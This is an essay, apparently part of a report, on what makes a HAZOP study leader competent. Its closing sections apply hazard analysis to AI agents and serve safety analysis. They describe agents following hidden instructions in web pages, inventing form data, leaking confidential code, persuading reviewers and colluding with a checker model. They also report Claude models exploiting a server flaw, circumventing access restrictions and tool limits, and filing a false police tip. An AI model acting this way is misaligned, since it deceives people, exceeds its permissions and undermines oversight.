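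Two of its consultants, Tew and Bridges (2017), say in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most analyses address less than 10 per cent of the hazards in these periods. They also say that fewer than about 30 per cent of analyses address damage mechanisms such as corrosion and vibration, which can cause a leak during normal running. Nobody knows the total number of hazards in these periods, so the 10 per cent figure is best read as an estimate by experienced auditors.

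To illustrate what would follow if that estimate is about right, suppose a hypothetical plant has 100 major accident scenarios, 30 in routine operation and 70 at other times. The 70 per cent share is the lower end of the consultancy's range for accidents. Suppose also that a strong leader's team finds 90 per cent of the scenarios in any period it studies, while a weak leader's team finds 70 per cent. Each team finds 10 per cent of the scenarios in periods it does not study.

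| | Routine scenarios found | Other scenarios found | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak leader, routine operation only | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Strong leader, routine operation only | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Weak leader, all periods | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| Strong leader, all periods | 27 | 63 | 90 |

On these numbers, the weak leader with a full scope finds more than twice as many scenarios as the strong leader with a narrow one, so a company that can afford only one improvement would gain more by widening the scope. In the table, replacing the weak leader also helps more when the scope is wider, adding 20 scenarios when the study covers everything but only six when it covers routine operation.

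The largest weakness in this argument is the step from accidents to scenarios. If 70 per cent of major accidents happen outside routine operation, it does not follow that 70 per cent of scenarios do. Start-up might have fewer scenarios, each much more likely to happen. That would still be a good reason to study start-up, but a count of scenarios would understate the benefit.

The consultancy also lacks the evidence to call poor leadership a small problem. In its experiments, two equally expert teams studied the same unit, so the results show how much good teams differ but not how much worse a bad team would be. Its own list of conditions for a good study includes a "fully competent and experienced" leader and a supporting scribe. Its ranking may still be right, since a team can't find hazards in a period it never discusses, but the consultancy sells fuller studies and has published no comparison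 of the two causes.

### Is the scope the leader's job?

Omitted periods, such as start-up, can explain missed hazards separately from poor leadership only if somebody other than the leader sets the scope. The Process Improvement Institute distinguishes a team that "is not allowed to" study these periods from one that "chooses not to". It says that in its own projects the usual reason was that the client did not agree to the work. A client's refusal to pay for a study of start-up does not necessarily show that the leader lacked skill, but a leader's failure to raise the subject does.

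Documents that describe the leader's work suggest that the leader has a good deal of influence over how a study is set up. Primatech says leaders usually draw up the list of nodes, and a leader who does so can propose a node for each step of the start-up procedure. New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, includes analysing the scope in its assessed standard for HAZOP work. Candidates have to consider the number and complexity of the nodes, the time per node, how mature the design is, and whether the time available matches the time the review should take. They also select the team as part of this task.

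Feltoe gives the leader "prime responsibility" for the quality of the review, but says that failings in the organisation can also compromise it. This seems the fairest way to divide responsibility. The leader should know which periods the study needs to cover, ask for the operating procedures and the time needed, and say in the report what the team left out, but the client decides whether to pay for that time.

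How much a leader matters therefore depends on whether the job includes setting the study's scope. In the invented plant, a strong leader who accepts a narrow scope finds six more scenarios than a weak one. A strong leader who persuades the client to include every period finds 62 more than a weak leader who doesn't ask. An experiment that gave both leaders a fixed list of nodes would measure only the difference during the meetings, and might miss the most valuable thing a good leader does.

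### Why company records can't easily settle it

Using a large company's own files to compare the findings of its better leaders with those of the rest could easily mislead, because companies don't assign leaders at random. A sensible manager gives the most difficult plants to the strongest leader.

Suppose that a company has a senior leader and a junior one, who each run ten studies, and that it somehow knows what share of the hazards each study found:

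| | Difficult plants | Simple plants | Average over ten studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior leader | 8 studies, 60% found | 2 studies, 90% found | 66% |
| Junior leader | 2 studies, 50% found | 8 studies, 80% found | 74% |

The senior leader does better on both kinds of plant but has the worse average, because eight of the senior leader's ten studies were of difficult plants. Accident records could also make the senior leader look worse, since difficult plants may have more accidents whoever leads the study. Counting the number of hazards found instead of the share found could favor the senior leader. Difficult plants usually have more hazards to find, so the senior leader's worksheets would be longer even if the two leaders were equally good.

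Other differences between studies tend to make good leaders look more effective than they are. A company that takes care to hire an excellent leader probably also keeps its drawings up to date, allows enough days for the study and releases its best operators for the meetings. Its studies would find more hazards than a careless company's even if the two companies swapped leaders. The team's knowledge is probably the most important of these differences, since the leader mostly asks the questions and the team answers them.

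Comparing only studies with equally good teams, drawings and schedules removes those differences, but it can also hide part of the leader's effect. Suppose a leader refuses to begin until the company sends the operator who knows that drivers run the pump by hand. The study then finds the hazard because of what the operator knows, and an analyst who adjusted for team quality would give the leader no credit for it. The analyst would need to know who brought in the operator, which attendance sheets do not record.

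## What must a leader know, and how is competence trained and tested?

Companies have to choose study leaders without knowing how many more hazards a better leader would find. They rely on practitioners' judgement of what a leader should know, but practitioners disagree about how much engineering knowledge the job requires and whether the leader should be an employee or an outsider.

An invented case helps with both disputes. A separator holds liquid and gas at 14 bar, and the liquid drains through a control valve into a drum rated for 4 bar. If the valve sticks open, the liquid runs out and gas follows it into the drum, which engineers call gas blow-by. When the team considers "pressure too high" in the drum, the process engineer says that the drum's relief valve will open, so the worst outcome is a small leak at a flange. The team agrees, but this is wrong because the designer sized the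 relief valve for a fire outside the drum, and gas would enter faster than the valve could release it. The pressure could approach 14 bar, which is 3.5 times the drum's rating. Miller and Lakhani think a vessel is almost certain to fail catastrophically at that multiple.

### How much engineering?

Feltoe wants the leader to be an expert in the HAZOP method and to leave the design to the team. The New South Wales Department of Planning seems to agree, since it wants everyone except the chairperson to be highly familiar with the drawings. But *The Leading Edge*, an article by Risktec, a consultancy in the TÜV Rheinland group, says the leader should also understand overpressure, blow-by and carryover (liquid swept along with gas) well enough to question the process engineer about whether a vessel would rupture or only leak.

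A leader could correct part of the error about the drum by applying the method, without any special knowledge of drums. Risktec expects a leader to make the team describe the worst consequence as if no safeguard worked. Here, the leader would ask what pressure the drum would reach if the relief valve stayed shut. The drawing gives both pressures, so the team would have to replace "small leak" with something much worse.

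The safeguard is harder to assess. The team has to decide whether the relief valve is good enough, and the process engineer says it is. To doubt this, the leader has to know that designers size relief valves for particular events, and that a valve big enough for a fire may be too small for blow-by. A leader who knows this asks, "Which case did you size it for?" If the answer is "fire", the team assigns someone to check the calculation. Without that knowledge, the leader can still ask, "How do we know?", but will probably hear the same confident answer again.

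Engineering knowledge helps a leader pick out the few answers about safeguards that need checking. The North Sea team that Turner timed wrote 201 lines in two days, and checking every safeguard by calculation would take far longer than the study. Risktec similarly says that leaders must know what they and the team do not know, so that they raise actions only where necessary.

Feltoe partly agrees with this view, because he also wants a leader with enough "engineering nous" to understand and drive the review. Risktec does not ask for an expert on the particular plant, and Primatech's *What Companies Should Look for in a PHA Facilitator* lists experience with the client's type of process among the factors that may matter less than companies think. Feltoe and Risktec still disagree about whether a leader needs a general background in process engineering. A railway engineer who had led many HAZOP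 studies might satisfy Feltoe but probably not Risktec. Risktec has the better argument on the drum case.

Some of what Risktec lists under engineering is closer to common sense. In one of its examples, an operator assures the team that it is routine to run 300 metres in full protective equipment, in 48°C heat, to reach an important valve in an emergency. The railway engineer could challenge this claim as well as anyone.

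Technical knowledge can also do harm if the leader uses it to answer questions instead of asking them. The leader in the CCPS account was a process engineer, and his confidence helped teach a whole site to dismiss "double jeopardy". If the leader of the drum study had said, "The relief valve covers that", an operator with doubts would have had two experts to contradict. This may be why most of the people Morrison surveyed rated interpersonal skills as equal to technical competence. Feltoe and Risktec both argue from experience, and neither compares what the two kinds of leader find.

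### Outsider or insider?

Feltoe rules out the design engineer as leader, who will defend the design, and the project manager, who will defend the budget. He accepts a leader from elsewhere in the same company, provided the company has someone suitable and does not need independence from a contractor. Rausand similarly defines an independent leader as one with no responsibility for the process. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* gives the usual reason for independence, that someone too close to a project may not direct the team objectively.

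Others prefer a complete outsider, at least for some projects. *Should Process Safety Practitioners be Independent?* (Paul Feltoe, 2026) recommends external facilitators for high-risk or high-profile projects. Paul Feltoe writes for the New Zealand consultancy where Colin Feltoe, the Feltoe quoted so far, also worked. He thinks people speak more openly to an independent leader, and that a leader who works in operations or on the project may play down risks without realising it. *Conscience for Hire* (2018), a conference paper, adds that long-serving employees come to accept their company's ethical habits as normal. It also describes groups in which everyone knows a bad decision is being made but nobody takes responsibility, because no one person's part looks wrong.

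Suppose the separator originally ran at 4 bar and the plant raised its pressure to 14 bar six years ago. At 4 bar, gas from the separator could not overpressure the drum, so the designer had no reason to size the relief valve for blow-by. An employee who remembers the change might check the relief valve first, while an outsider would see only the current pressure on the drawing.

An employee is more likely to know that a change needs questioning, but may have approved it or may sit next to the person who did. An outsider can ask, "Which case did you size it for?" without accusing a colleague, and can ask again if the answer is vague.

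*Conscience for Hire* goes too far when it says that outside facilitators "will be insulated" from the pressures on staff. A consultant hired by the project manager may want to be hired again, and recommending a new relief valve with larger pipework could delay the project. Paul Feltoe similarly warns that an engineering consultancy's commercial interests may influence the facilitators it supplies, and that inexperienced facilitators are more likely to give way. His own firm sells independent facilitation, so he stands to gain from this warning, but it seems sound.

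Companies have several compromises available:

- The leader comes from another site or department of the same company, as Colin Feltoe allows.
- The plant's owner checks the leader's experience and sets the time and quality the study needs, so that the contractor cannot cut them.
- The leader reports to someone other than the project manager, who stays out of the workshops.
- An independent process engineer joins the team to supply the technical challenge.
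- A quality assurance manager watches for omissions and for departures from the agreed scope, and alerts the leader during the meeting.

The second and third come from Paul Feltoe and the last from Primatech. Eames (2022) has a section on the independent process engineer in *The HAZOP Leader's Handbook* and also urges leaders to make sure they are independent themselves. In the drum study, this engineer would be well placed to ask about the relief valve, and the leader could then manage with less engineering knowledge. However, every extra role makes the meeting larger and slower.

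For most dangerous plants, the best arrangement is probably an outside leader with a well-informed insider on the team, because other people can more easily make up for a leader's lack of plant knowledge than for a lack of freedom to ask questions. The insider also has to help before the meetings. A leader who first learns of a pressure change in the third session may have to wait for someone to find the old relief calculation, which the leader could have requested earlier, while choosing nodes.

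### Learning to lead with a coach in the room

*Building Competency in Internal PHA/HAZOP Leaders* (Bridges, 2018) sets out an unusually detailed training path. Bridges is president of the Process Improvement Institute, which sells this training and, by his count, had taught more than 5,000 leaders. He hopes companies will develop their own experts and use outsiders like his staff only until then.

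Candidates normally need an engineering degree, though about ten years in an operations role can replace it. They take one-day introductions to process safety management, human factors and process hazard analysis, then move through up to three grades of leadership.

| | Small changes to a plant | Whole units and major projects | Updates of earlier studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum working experience | 4 years | 7 years | 8 years |
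| Part of it in operations or production engineering | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Classroom training | 2 days | 5 days | 2 days, plus 5 days on related subjects |
| Practice with a coach | 2–3 days, covering 4–8 reviews | 1–3 weeks of meetings, plus 1–2 weeks of work afterwards | About 1 week of meetings and 1 week of other work |
| Practice without a coach | 6 reviews | 2–3 weeks of meetings | 1 study |
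| Final decision | Expert certifies or refuses | Expert certifies or refuses | Expert certifies or refuses |

The company's process engineer from the tank example, who had taken a two-day course and participated in six studies, would be near the start of this path. If she had four years' experience and her instructor had rated her highly, an expert would sit beside her while she led reviews of small changes with real teams. She would then lead six more reviews alone, and the expert would review all her work before deciding. To lead the study of a whole unit, she would need three more years of experience, then five to nine weeks of training and practice.

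This path differs from an ordinary course mainly in its coaching. Bridges thinks that practice without an expert does not build the necessary skill, and that exams and case studies cannot fully measure it. A candidate might write a perfect answer about production blocking and still talk over a quiet operator in a HAZOP session. A coach would notice this and could mention it at the first break.

Bridges's data give some support to his doubts about exams. He reports the exam scores of a class of 19 engineers, whom the instructors also rated as leaders. The six rated "very good" or "excellent" averaged 96 per cent, and the other 13 averaged 95. Everyone scored above 85 per cent, so the exam could hardly have separated good leaders from poor ones. But the ratings are classroom impressions, and Bridges doesn't report who went on to lead well.

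His standards allow only candidates rated "very good" or better to continue to coaching, which would have meant six of the 19 in this class. His case histories show how much the proportion can vary. At one petrochemical site, the institute trained 15 engineers, coached the best eight for two weeks and certified four leaders and three scribes. At another, it trained about 30 engineers to review small changes only, and certified all but one.

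The first site had decided beforehand that it needed four leaders, and the second that it needed 30. The numbers certified may therefore partly reflect how many leaders each client wanted. This could be innocent, since a site that needs four leaders has little reason to keep coaching a fifth, and reviews of small changes are easier to lead. Still, a trainer who is paid to produce leaders and also decides who passes has a conflict of interest. A second assessor from outside the firm would reduce it.

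Bridges's approach also depends heavily on the quality of the expert. He asks how a non-expert could judge a leader's competence, but the same question applies to whoever certified the expert. Coaching passes on habits effectively, including bad ones. The CCPS leader had led many of his site's studies and could easily have become its coach, and he would then have marked candidates down for pursuing scenarios that involved two failures.

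### Are most contract leaders unqualified?

Bridges warns companies to take care when hiring contract leaders and scribes because "90% or more appear to be unqualified to this standard". He doesn't say how many people he assessed or how. He argues that only an expert who has watched a leader at work can judge that leader properly, but probably no one has watched most of the contract leaders in the industry.

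The figure also depends on what "to this standard" requires. A consultant who had led studies for 20 years would fall short if he had spent only three years in operations, or if no recognised expert had coached him at the start, however many hazards his teams had found. The figure could therefore be right about how few people have followed this path and still give a client little information about the quality of leaders' work. Bridges also has a commercial reason to believe it, since unqualified leaders are potential customers. But his firm has audited thousands of studies, so he has probably seen many poor ones. The figure is best treated as a warning from an experienced practitioner with a commercial interest.

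His advice on vetting contractors is useful even if the figure is wrong. He suggests interviewing them, giving them a short test on a moderately complex scenario such as gas blow-by, and observing them during the first week of the study on site. A candidate for the drum study could spend ten minutes with the drawing and explain what would happen if the level valve stuck open. Failing to ask about the relief valve would reveal a gap in the candidate's competence that might not be apparent from a certificate.

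### What the other tests look at

Baybutt (2014), in *Competence of PHA Teams*, complains that companies consider people qualified to lead merely because they have read a book, attended a short course, served as scribe or taken part in one study. He wants external bodies to certify leaders against defined criteria, including academic qualifications, experience, facilitation skills, training, references, an examination and work products such as reports of past studies.

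Baybutt separates a leader's technical attributes from personal ones, such as impartiality, stamina and a personality strong enough to control the team without being overbearing. He thinks assessors can test technical competence with questions, demonstrations and observation, but the ability to read people is harder to assess. He favours aptitude and personality tests for prospective leaders. A high score might show that someone is calm and organised, but it would be weak evidence that they would notice an operator who had stopped talking.

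New Zealand's public test for HAZOP leaders is NZQA's unit standard *Lead a Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) study in the workplace* (2021), which sets out what candidates must demonstrate to earn a national credit. Candidates explain how common equipment fails, including pumps, valves and pressure relief devices, so NZQA's position on technical knowledge is closer to Risktec's than to Colin Feltoe's. They give three situations that suit a HAZOP study and three that don't. They also lead a study at work and deal with any difficulties that arise, such as a dominant personality, a defensive designer, a quiet participant or fatigue.

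This covers much more of the job than a written exam, but candidates have to do nearly everything "in accordance with organisational requirements", so they are judged largely against their employer's own procedure. At the site CCPS describes, a candidate who rejected every double failure might have passed. Assessors must have an engineering qualification, membership of a professional engineering body, or a science degree with practical engineering experience, but they don't need to have led a HAZOP study, which Bridges would strongly object to.

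Training companies can bundle the assessment with a short course. *HAZOP Leader IChemE Approved*, a two-day online course from the Feltoes' firm, Safety Solutions, includes the unit standard in its price unless the customer declines it. For an extra fee, a consultant gives four hours of individual help, which can include supporting the new leader in an online workshop. Four hours might cover one session, whereas Bridges recommends that a coach attend for at least a week.

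Commercial certificates vary even more. TÜV Rheinland's *HAZOP Leader (TÜV)* describes a certificate that requires a five-day course, during which instructors assess leadership through exercises. Candidates who pass this assessment take a four-hour exam and need 60 per cent in each of its two parts. The certificate is valid for five years.

Applicants also need at least five years' experience of HAZOP, but TÜV Rheinland's *Participant Eligibility Form* (2026) explains that this does not have to add up to five years of work. Applicants must have contributed significantly to several studies over a period of at least five years, including as both scribe and leader. Three ten-day studies spread over those years might qualify, with only 30 days of meetings, though an expert reviews each application and could refuse it. Comparing this requirement directly with Bridges's seven years would be misleading,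 because those are years of work in general.

The three-day course in IChemE's *HAZOP Leadership and Management* ends with an assessment, and people who score at least 70 per cent receive a pass certificate. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, sensibly warns that this is not a formal accreditation as a HAZOP leader, since a client could easily mistake one for the other. Risknowlogy's *Gain the Skills to Lead HAZOP Sessions with Confidence* describes a self-paced course of about 12 hours, which leaves little chance to see how someone leads a team discussion.

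ABS Group's *Certification Programs* requires candidates to lead studies after their classroom training. To become a certified leader, a candidate with a degree needs two years' experience, a course, an exam and managers' recommendations for two later studies, with at least 40 hours of leading. The advanced grade requires at least two more studies, and the candidate submits the two most recent reports with their completed worksheets.

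The table compares what each scheme examines. "Findings" means anything that shows what hazards the candidate's teams identified.

| Scheme | Knowledge | Conduct in the room | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridges | Instructor's rating on the course | Expert coaches real meetings and judges skill | Expert reviews the reports |
| NZQA | Equipment, law and methods | Candidate leads a study at work | Recorded causes, consequences and safeguards |
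| Baybutt (proposed) | Examination | Assessment of facilitation skills | Work products |
| TÜV Rheinland | Four-hour exam | Exercises on the course | None |
| IChemE | Assessment after the course | No separate test described | None |
| ABS Group, leader | Exam | Managers' recommendations | None |
| ABS Group, advanced leader | One further course | No further test described | Two reports with worksheets |

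Direct observation of real meetings is probably the most informative test of a leader's competence, though it costs far more than an exam. An assessor who only reads reports has the same difficulty as an auditor. The drum study's worksheet would show a cause, a consequence and a relief valve, and the assessor would need to know the valve's design basis to see the error. The coach in Bridges's scheme would hear the process engineer say "small leak" and could notice that nobody asks why.

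A single good performance doesn't guarantee later ones. Colin Feltoe wants companies to adopt a competence standard with an audit that would remove people who are unsuited to leading, whatever their qualifications. Eames, who trained, mentored and assessed HAZOP leaders as a consultant, also treats competence as something leaders have to develop and demonstrate. An occasional visit from an experienced leader would be an inexpensive way to check competence, and might reveal bad habits formed since certification.

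### Training the scribe

In the drum study, a typist would just enter "relief valve" as a safeguard. A scribe who knew some process engineering might ask which event the valve was for, a question the leader had missed. Lihoutech wants a secretary with enough technical knowledge to understand the discussion, even though they may contribute little to it. Colin Feltoe puts the record first and lets the scribe join the discussion only as far as the recording allows. Under this rule, a scribe can ask about the relief valve, since the answer belongs in the record, but should not start designing a new valve.

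Of these sources, only Bridges describes a separate certification for scribes. Scribes take the same five-day course as leaders of major studies, and an expert coaches them and reviews their documentation. This seems worthwhile, because a scribe who has practised leading will know why a vague entry causes trouble later.

In the class of 19, the instructors gave 17 people the same rating for scribing as for leading. The two skills may well go together, since both depend on understanding the discussion, but leading also requires managing people. The instructors may therefore have formed one general impression of each person and used it for both ratings. A company choosing scribes from such ratings would learn little about who writes clearly under pressure.

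Scribing is also a common step towards leading, and TÜV Rheinland requires it of applicants. Scribes watch many discussions and can see which ones produce usable entries. Baybutt is right that this experience isn't sufficient, because a scribe can record hundreds of scenarios without ever having to interrupt a senior engineer.

### Do people who pass find more hazards?

None of these schemes appears to have published data comparing its results with the hazards that studies later found or missed. Bridges reports that certified leaders at one site have performed each study well, but gives no measurements. The certificate providers describe their requirements and pass marks, but a pass mark of 60 or 70 per cent has no known relation to the share of hazards that a leader's team will find.

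Baybutt acknowledges the gap and thinks that catastrophic incidents are too rare to fill it. He concludes that companies still need metrics to relate teams' assessed competence to their performance. Primatech's *Competency Requirements For PHA Teams*, which summarises a 2015 journal article on the same framework, presents such metrics as a way to validate the selection criteria. Primatech sells leader training, so both it and its clients would benefit from a successful validation.

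Baybutt proposes metrics that include the average time taken to identify a scenario, the number of scenarios relative to the size and complexity of the process, departures from the study's guidelines, and audit findings. These would not establish whether a leader is competent. A leader could reduce the average time by hurrying and increase the number of scenarios by splitting one into three. In the drum study, all four metrics could look excellent, because the team identified the overpressure and quickly recorded it as harmless.

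Bridges's suggested test on gas blow-by comes closer to measuring what a leader would find, because the assessor knows the right answer beforehand. But a single scenario is a small sample, and contractors would soon tell each other about a question that assessors often used.

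## Which of a leader's skills carry over to language models and agents?

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, over many steps. A HAZOP leader who moved from studying chemical plants to studying agents would still know how to get a quiet person to speak. But the leader's questions about a plant depend on drawings, numerical limits and a long history of failures, which are only partly available for an agent.

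### What the leader would miss from the plant

In the tank example, the leader marked a node on a drawing that showed every pipe, valve and instrument. An agent's developers can make a similar drawing of the software around the model, showing the tools it can use, the sources of its instructions and the people who approve its actions. The model would be a single box on that drawing. It contains billions of numbers, with no labelled parts that correspond to a pump or a valve. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, treats the model's inner workings as a separate research area and argues that analysts can still study the system around it. This is sensible, but it means the team can't divide the component most likely to surprise them into smaller parts.

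A team can instead divide the agent's work into stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, uses five (perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn) but says that agents need not be structured this way. Stages can serve as nodes, but what the agent takes in at one stage can change how it behaves at another. For example, it may read a web page that contains an instruction and then follow that instruction. In a plant, by contrast, solvent passing through a pump cannot reset the controller that stops the pump. BSI's warning that a team working node by node can miss hazards involving several nodes therefore matters more for agents than for most plants.

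The design intent is also harder to write down. The tank's designer could state it in numbers, but part of an agent's intent comes from whoever types the request, possibly months after the study. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots that take instructions in ordinary language, argues that hazard analysis based on a fixed list of functions "fundamentally fails" when open-ended instructions create the behaviour, and it proposes a replacement method. The claim seems too strong for an agent with one narrow job, because a team can write down that agent's intent. For a general assistant, the team would have to choose a sample of tasks, and its findings might not apply to the rest.

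The guide words MORE and LESS work well on properties of an agent that have natural ranges, such as the number of forms it submits, the money it spends or the time it takes. The truth of a sentence and the suitability of a message have no such scale, so the team has to describe in words what would count as a departure. A pump at a given setting delivers about the same flow each time, but an agent may do the same task differently, so an engineer can often say only how frequently the agent will do something.

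Plants have well-known ways of failing, and the analysts of the Danish distillation unit could check their work against about 2,000 accident histories. Lists of agent hazards are more recent. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects hazards from several of them, including a Chinese standards report, guidance from national cybersecurity agencies and a top-ten list from OWASP, a software security organisation. A leader can now start from these lists, but a list based on today's models may fit later models badly, whereas transmitters still stick in much the same way as they did thirty years ago.

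Nobody has twenty years' experience of running a particular model, as an operator might have of running a plant. The closest equivalent to that operator may be someone who reads records of the agent's runs, handles users' complaints or has tried to break it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) shows how quickly people can gain some of this experience. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, permanent storage and access to system tools on an isolated server. They produced eleven case studies of the agents' behaviour without using guide words or a worksheet.

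The leader would be able to test for failures more safely with an agent than at a plant. A team would not overfill a solvent tank to check its alarm, but it can run an agent overnight in an isolated test environment. When a developer says, "It would never do that", the leader can ask for a hundred trial runs. If the behaviour appears in none of them, its true rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, using the conventional 95 per cent confidence limit.

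### Attempts so far

Nobody appears to have published an account of a HAZOP workshop on a language model or an agent, although companies may have held some privately. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP among the strategies that could make systems built on language models safer, along with FMEA, the method the hospital teams used on antibiotics. The published trials either cover other machines or use other methods.

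Much of the early work was about whether safety engineering suited machine learning at all. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners in industry for their views on FMEA and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An STPA analyst starts with the losses to prevent, maps which people and machines control which others, and looks for ways each command could become unsafe. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that the study found both methods could help in principle, but that it was unclear whether anyone had used them in practice. By then, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) had tried both in a case study of how developers build text-to-image systems.

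In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP for an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. They divided 11 nodes among three levels: the vehicle, the process of developing its image-recognition model, and the inside of that model. The usual guide words worked on the first level. For example, if the camera data stops, the vehicle takes NO action and the current pushes it off course, so they suggest a backup guidance system that uses sound.

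On the second level, the nodes included "labeling", which means marking what each training picture shows. Labeling mistakes can make the model less accurate. Qi and colleagues call this a "latent hazard" because it harms nobody until the model steers a vehicle. They also had to redefine guide words. MORE, which could mean too much water in a plant, became "a large amount of data", although developers often want as much data as they can get.

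The paper assumes a team of experts is already in place, so it offers no evidence about how to lead one. Its third level is also hard to apply to language models. An image recogniser has separate stages for picking out features and detecting objects, but a language model uses the same components to write a poem and to fill in a form.

*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024), an ethical HAZOP of a humanoid home-assistance robot called Ari, comes closer to a real workshop. It used seven guide words to look for ethical hazards. The five authors were the only participants, three with the robot and two online, and their description of the procedure doesn't identify a leader. They defined a deviation as a difference from what the user expects, instead of what the designer intended. This definition could help with general-purpose assistants, where the designer may not have thought of the task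 but the user nearly always expects something.

The workshop covered three functions, which makes 21 pairings of guide word and function before the team considers the robot's appearance or how independently it acts. The participants ran out of time and fully discussed only some of the pairings. For one function, in which Ari notices that the user may be lonely and offers to set up a video call, they recorded 11 hazards. The guide word MORE led to seven of them. Most participants thought they could have found four of those seven without the method but would probably have missed the other three, such as a user who starts to doubt their own feelings because the robot keeps suggesting that they are lonely.

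This is weak evidence that the method finds more, because people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have missed, and these people had designed the method. Stronger evidence is that two of the 11 hazards were absent from BS 8611, a British Standard that lists ethical hazards of robots. The workshop provides little evidence about leading, though. Menon and colleagues want a process that lets vulnerable users raise concerns without learning technical language, but no such user took part, so nobody had to encourage one to speak.

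Mylius analysed a hypothetical agent and did so alone, without a workshop. In his scenario, an AI company uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, and the agent might send confidential code outside the company. He began with a list of 18 hazards and worked through four unsafe control actions in detail. In one, staff detect the leak but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished. In another, the agent persuades the human reviewer that suspicious work is trustworthy.

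Mylius compared his results with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario and found contributing factors that the sketch had not spelled out. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same factors. He recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which also applies STPA, shows that the results can be demanding. One of its constraints requires safeguards to always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities, so somebody would have to keep measuring those capabilities.

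Mylius thinks that STPA fills gaps left by HAZOP, because complex systems can fail through interactions even when every part works as designed. The shutdown example supports him, because a HAZOP team whose nodes were all software might never discuss a manager who wants the work finished. Still, a HAZOP leader would find much of STPA familiar. The analyst asks whether each command could cause harm if someone fails to give it, gives it when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it going for the wrong length of time. The HAZOP guidewords NO, LATE and BEFORE prompt similar questions.

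The larger change might be in how the leader works with people. For a trial, Mylius suggests that one or two analysts collect details from people who know the system and then build the model of who controls what. The analysts would need to interview well, but they would need less skill at leading a group discussion.

### An agent that fills in forms

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to register staff for conferences. An employee asks it to register three colleagues for an event. It finds the organiser's website, fills in the forms and reports back. The leader proposes five nodes:

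- the employee's instruction
- the content of the web pages
- the agent's plan
- the tool call, which is the step where the agent types into a form or submits it
- the report to the employee

The team starts with the tool call because that is where the agent changes something outside the company. When the leader asks for the design intent, the developer says, "It fills in the form correctly." The leader asks which form, with what information, and how many times. After some discussion, the scribe records that for each of the three colleagues, the agent enters the name, job title and work email from the staff list into the organiser's registration form. The agent then shows the completed form to the employee and submits it once, within ten minutes of approval.

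| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action to consider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MORE | Agent submits a colleague's form more than once | The site shows no confirmation, so the agent tries again | Company pays twice | Software outside the model blocks a second submission |
| OTHER THAN | Agent submits a different form | The registration page fails to load, and the agent finds a ticket reseller | Staff details go to a stranger | Browser allows only approved sites |
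| AS WELL AS | Agent enters something beyond the three details | The form requires a phone number, and the agent invents one | Organiser holds false information; a stranger may get calls | Agent stops and asks when information is missing |
| LATE | Agent submits long after approval | The site is down for an hour, and the agent keeps trying | The price has risen, or the colleague has made other plans | Approval expires after ten minutes |

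All four guide words make sense here because the team stated the intent as counts, names and times. If the scribe had recorded only "fills in the form correctly", the team would have had nothing to apply AS WELL AS to. The same hazard can also appear at another node. At the page-content node, AS WELL AS suggests a page that contains hidden instructions as well as a form, which is another way for staff details to reach a stranger.

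The developer might object that the agent already has instructions to wait for approval. As with the tank's alarm, the leader should ask what the safeguard depends on. If only an instruction makes the agent wait, the safeguard depends on the same model whose behaviour is in doubt. A separate program that keeps the submit button locked until the employee clicks to approve does not have this weakness.

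A second copy of the model that checks the first is an intermediate case. It may share the first copy's blind spots, and Mylius also allows that the two could collude.

### What agents did on real websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic described four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

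In the best-known case, a model sent the police a false tip about a murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it wrote in a form on a Philadelphia police site that it might have information about an unsolved case. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

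Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic on the model's instructions. The model was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

A HAZOP leader could have exposed this gap before applying any guide words. A design intent describes what should happen, so to write one the leader would have had to ask what the model was allowed to submit, and to whom. The instructions only listed prohibitions, which left everything else open.

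Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of its findings, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, the company thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. But it also expects people to give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on further safeguards such as training and automatic classifiers.

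The worksheet above clearly matches only one of the four categories, the submission of sensitive forms. The OTHER THAN row is especially close, because Park describes a model that went to a real form when a practice form would not open. The AS WELL AS row resembles the false tip, in which the model made up what it had seen. A team might identify the restricted-data and software-flaw cases by applying OTHER THAN to how the agent obtains information, particularly if a security specialist was present. The link-shortening case seems hardest to foresee, since few people would think to write "the agent respects the length limit on web addresses" into a design intent.

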